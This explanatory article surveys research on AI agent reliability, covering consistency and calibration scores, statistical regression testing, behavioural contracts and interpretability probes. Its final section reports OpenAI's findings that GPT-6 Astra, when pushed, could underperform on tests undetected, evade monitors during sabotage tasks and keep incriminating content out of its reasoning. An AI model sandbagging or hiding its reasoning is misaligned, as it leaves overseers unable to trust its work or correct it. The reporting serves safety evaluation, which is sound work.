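Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, which they define as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and almost absent on GAIA. This may be because agents use a fixed set of tools on tau-bench and the open web on GAIA, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

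The table compares three agents from the tracker. All scores except the success rate run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Same order of actions in each run | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
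| Same success rate after rephrasing | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The least accurate agent has a high outcome consistency because it fails most tasks every time. The eight agents that succeed 44% to 71% of the time are a better comparison for the most accurate agents. These eight score between 0.55 and 0.73, while the four most accurate score between 0.81 and 0.87, so the best agents seem more consistent than average ones. This is partly because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary.

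Even when an agent succeeds repeatedly, it may work differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied a lot, especially on the GAIA benchmark, which makes costs hard to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

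Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but rephrased instructions caused more trouble. A score of 0.84 for rephrasing means an agent that normally solves 75% of its tasks solves about 63% when they are reworded. The effect was larger on GAIA, where a reworded request can lead to a completely different web search, than on tau-bench, where it usually still leads to the same few tool calls.

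The clearest gains were in calibration. The score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, so a rise from 0.36 to 0.93 means the gap shrank from 64 percentage points to 7. Claude models generally did best, but all the agents were still overconfident on tau-bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Agents improved less at reporting higher confidence when they succeed than when they fail. On tau-bench, newer models were generally better at this than older ones, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their success rate even modestly by skipping tasks where they reported low confidence. On GAIA there was no clear improvement, and some of the newest models did worse. Users of these models may know roughly how many answers are wrong without knowing which ones to check.

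Newer agents also broke fewer rules. Most remaining violations on tau-bench involved wrong charges or refunds, and serious violations were rare. These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which may be wrong.

The overall score probably makes progress look slower than it is. A third of it is robustness, where every agent on the tracker already scores between 0.84 and 0.99 and has little room to improve. The separate measures are more informative, and they show large gains in calibration and rule-following but much smaller ones in consistency and in recognising failures.

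### Results for newer models

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton, all four were noticeably more accurate, but their reliability didn't improve at nearly the same rate. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't show whether the latest models follow the same pattern.

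The researchers also repaired the GAIA scaffold. Before the repair, agents could find the answers in a local file and on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and a missing piece of software made them fail every task with an Excel file. A high consistency score can hide this last kind of fault, because the formula treats an agent that fails a task every time as perfectly consistent.

### Would enough ability make reliability redundant?

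One could argue that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because a sufficiently able agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can report 100% confidence every time without being wrong. The consistency formula also supports this argument, since the lowest possible outcome consistency rises from 0.36 at an average success rate of 80% to 0.96 at 99%.

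Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only when agents are almost perfectly accurate, and current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Until then, it matters whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or at random, and whether it does much worse when someone rewords the tasks.

The success rate an agent needs depends on the work. Rabanser and colleagues estimate in their post that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before reliability stopped mattering. If a shop's agent handled 10,000 refunds a day, it would make 100 mistakes a day at a 99% success rate, ten at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%. A programmer who reviews every change an agent makes can accept a much lower rate.

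The researchers also acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If they are right, the straight line is far too optimistic, but their data come from agents well below these levels and can't show whether they are.

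The study is limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold could change the results. Because 26 tasks are so few, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time could easily score 9 percentage points higher or lower on another 26 similar tasks. Comparisons between agents are more accurate because all the agents attempted the same tasks. Using a temperature of 0 may also make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings people normally use.

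### Testing an agent after a change

A regression is a drop in performance after a change, such as a new prompt or model. In ordinary software, a test that used to pass and now fails usually reveals a regression. *CASPER* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for systems built on language models, because their results vary even when nothing has changed. It looks instead for drops across groups of related test cases.

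In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes adding a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. He calculates that it takes about 100 runs per scenario to detect a drop of 10 percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. For 50 scenarios, that is 5,000 runs. If each run costs $5 to $15, as he estimates for complex agents, a single check costs $25,000 to $75,000.

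Testers can get by with fewer runs if they stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj adapts the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to do this. Suppose that an agent used to succeed 90% of the time, and a tester wants to know whether its success rate has dropped to 80%. A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, and a success is 8/9 as likely. The tester therefore starts with the number 1, doubles it after each failure and multiplies it by 8/9 after each success. With the same error risks as before, she concludes that the agent got worse if the number reaches 18, which takes five failures if every run fails. She concludes that it didn't if the number falls to about 0.105, which takes 20 successes if every run succeeds. Between those limits, the result is inconclusive and she keeps testing.

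Bhardwaj reports that this method reduced the number of runs by 78%. He tested his own tool on three scenarios, and the 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, so the tasks were probably much simpler than those of an agent that costs $5 per run. He also reports that in one test, comparing detailed records of the agents' behaviour detected 86% of changes, while pass-or-fail results detected none. But somebody still has to decide whether the new behaviour is worse.

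Programmers of ordinary software can save time by running only the tests that a change could affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that developers can't tell which test questions a change to an agent will affect. It therefore estimates the full score from earlier results and part of a new run, but it didn't measure how often this would miss a regression. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, prompts or underlying documents change substantially. The tests check for problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and allow the wording to differ.

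Developers can also turn a failed run into a repeatable test. *Chronicle* (2026) records the model's replies and the tools' results, then replays some of them while new code runs in place of the rest. In its developers' test, six recorded failures replayed identically 20 times each. A programmer can use these replays to check whether a repair to the scaffold would have prevented the failure, but not to predict what the model will write next time.

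### Contracts and checks on each step

A behavioural contract is a partial specification for an agent. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract has five parts: the conditions that must hold beforehand, the request, a set of acceptable outcomes, a way to judge the run, and limits on what the agent may do. A contract for a refund agent might require a verified customer and an order record, and cap the amount. It could accept a refund, a justified refusal, or a transfer to a human employee. Such a contract is easier to write than a specification with one correct output for every possible request.

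Programmers can write some of these rules precisely enough for an ordinary program to check. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up the same reservation. A program can verify this from the list of tool calls, regardless of what the model wrote. However, an agent could follow this rule and still cancel a reservation that the customer wanted to keep.

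*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services check an agent's intermediate steps. They record every model call and tool call, replace the model's replies with fixed ones where a test must be repeatable, and write ordinary tests for what should happen at each step. When a test fails, the engineer can see which step caused the failure, which is often unclear from a wrong final answer alone.

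Fixed workflows also make the order of steps predictable. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent could explore different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan once customers use it. This might work better for a shop's refunds, where most requests are alike, than for software repairs, where each bug may need a different search.

Ordinary code can also check some of an agent's outputs, such as software repairs and refunds. How much such a check guarantees depends on what it tests. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tool that forces a model's tool calls into a valid format, though the model can still call the wrong tool. The paper also describes a system that mathematically checked a plan for coordinating agents but left the order of steps to the prompts, so the agents might not follow the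 plan when they ran.

Their survey covers 355 papers, and most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments. Of the 264 contributions on testing, 230 rely on such experiments and only about ten offer evidence closer to real use. The survey finds the research less conclusive about how reliable agents are over repeated runs and whether tests predict failures in operation. Engineers have many more ways to test and restrict agents than a few years ago, but little proof of how well these methods work in practice.

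### Can a model's internals predict its behaviour?

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. They often test an explanation by changing part of the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether the explanation predicts what the model will do with new kinds of input, which is closer to what a user needs.

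Researchers trained 270 small models to judge sequences of brackets, using examples that fitted two different rules. One rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The rules disagree about sequences such as ")(", which has one bracket of each kind but isn't nested, and the training data included no such sequences. All the models were at least 99% accurate on the kinds of sequences they were trained on, so ordinary tests couldn't show which rule a model had learned.

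The researchers then looked at the models' attention patterns to see which parts of the input they used. In some models, these patterns tracked where the nesting broke down in familiar sequences, and those models usually applied the nesting rule to the new sequences too. But when the researchers switched off parts of the network with this pattern, some of those parts turned out to have been making the models less likely to follow the rule. A pattern can therefore help to predict a model's behaviour without causing it.

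*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to predict whether full-sized language models would answer correctly. One task asked whether an item's price was between two amounts. The researchers first located the part of the model's activity that represents the relevant comparison. To assess a new answer, they copied that part of the activity from the new question into the model while it worked on other questions it was known to answer correctly. If the copied activity led to the same answer there, the model was probably using its usual method, and the new answer was more likely to be correct.

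Across five tasks, this method improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It was most useful when the researchers changed the questions, for example by replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign. This is progress in prediction, but each question had a single answer, and the researchers had to know how the model solved the task before they could apply the method. Nobody has a comparable description of how a model repairs a large program.

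Simpler methods train a classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's internal activity. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), probes detected whether Llama-3.3-70B was giving creative answers about everyday objects. Their accuracy dropped by 5 to 6 percentage points on an object that wasn't in the training data, such as a bowl after training on a brick, a stapler and a paperclip. That is a small loss, but the new object was still an everyday one, so the data had changed little. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites evidence that some probes fail when the data changes, and notes that a model may represent a concept without using it.

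In the most direct test on agents, the North Carolina State team used models' internal activity to predict which runs of the same task would fail, and did hardly better than guessing. Researchers can already use interpretability to predict some behaviour in small models and on narrow questions, but there is little evidence that they can do this for an agent's long and varied work.

### Written reasoning has become harder to monitor

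Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this helps only as long as the model writes down the important parts.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that this monitoring works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

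These results show what Astra can do when told to hide its actions, but not that it often does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

Some of that drop could reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. The monitors still have access to an agent's actions, so a deleted database would be hard to overlook, but deliberately poor work is much harder to detect without informative reasoning. A model can therefore behave better on average while its developer has more trouble explaining its actions. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the models' written reasoning.
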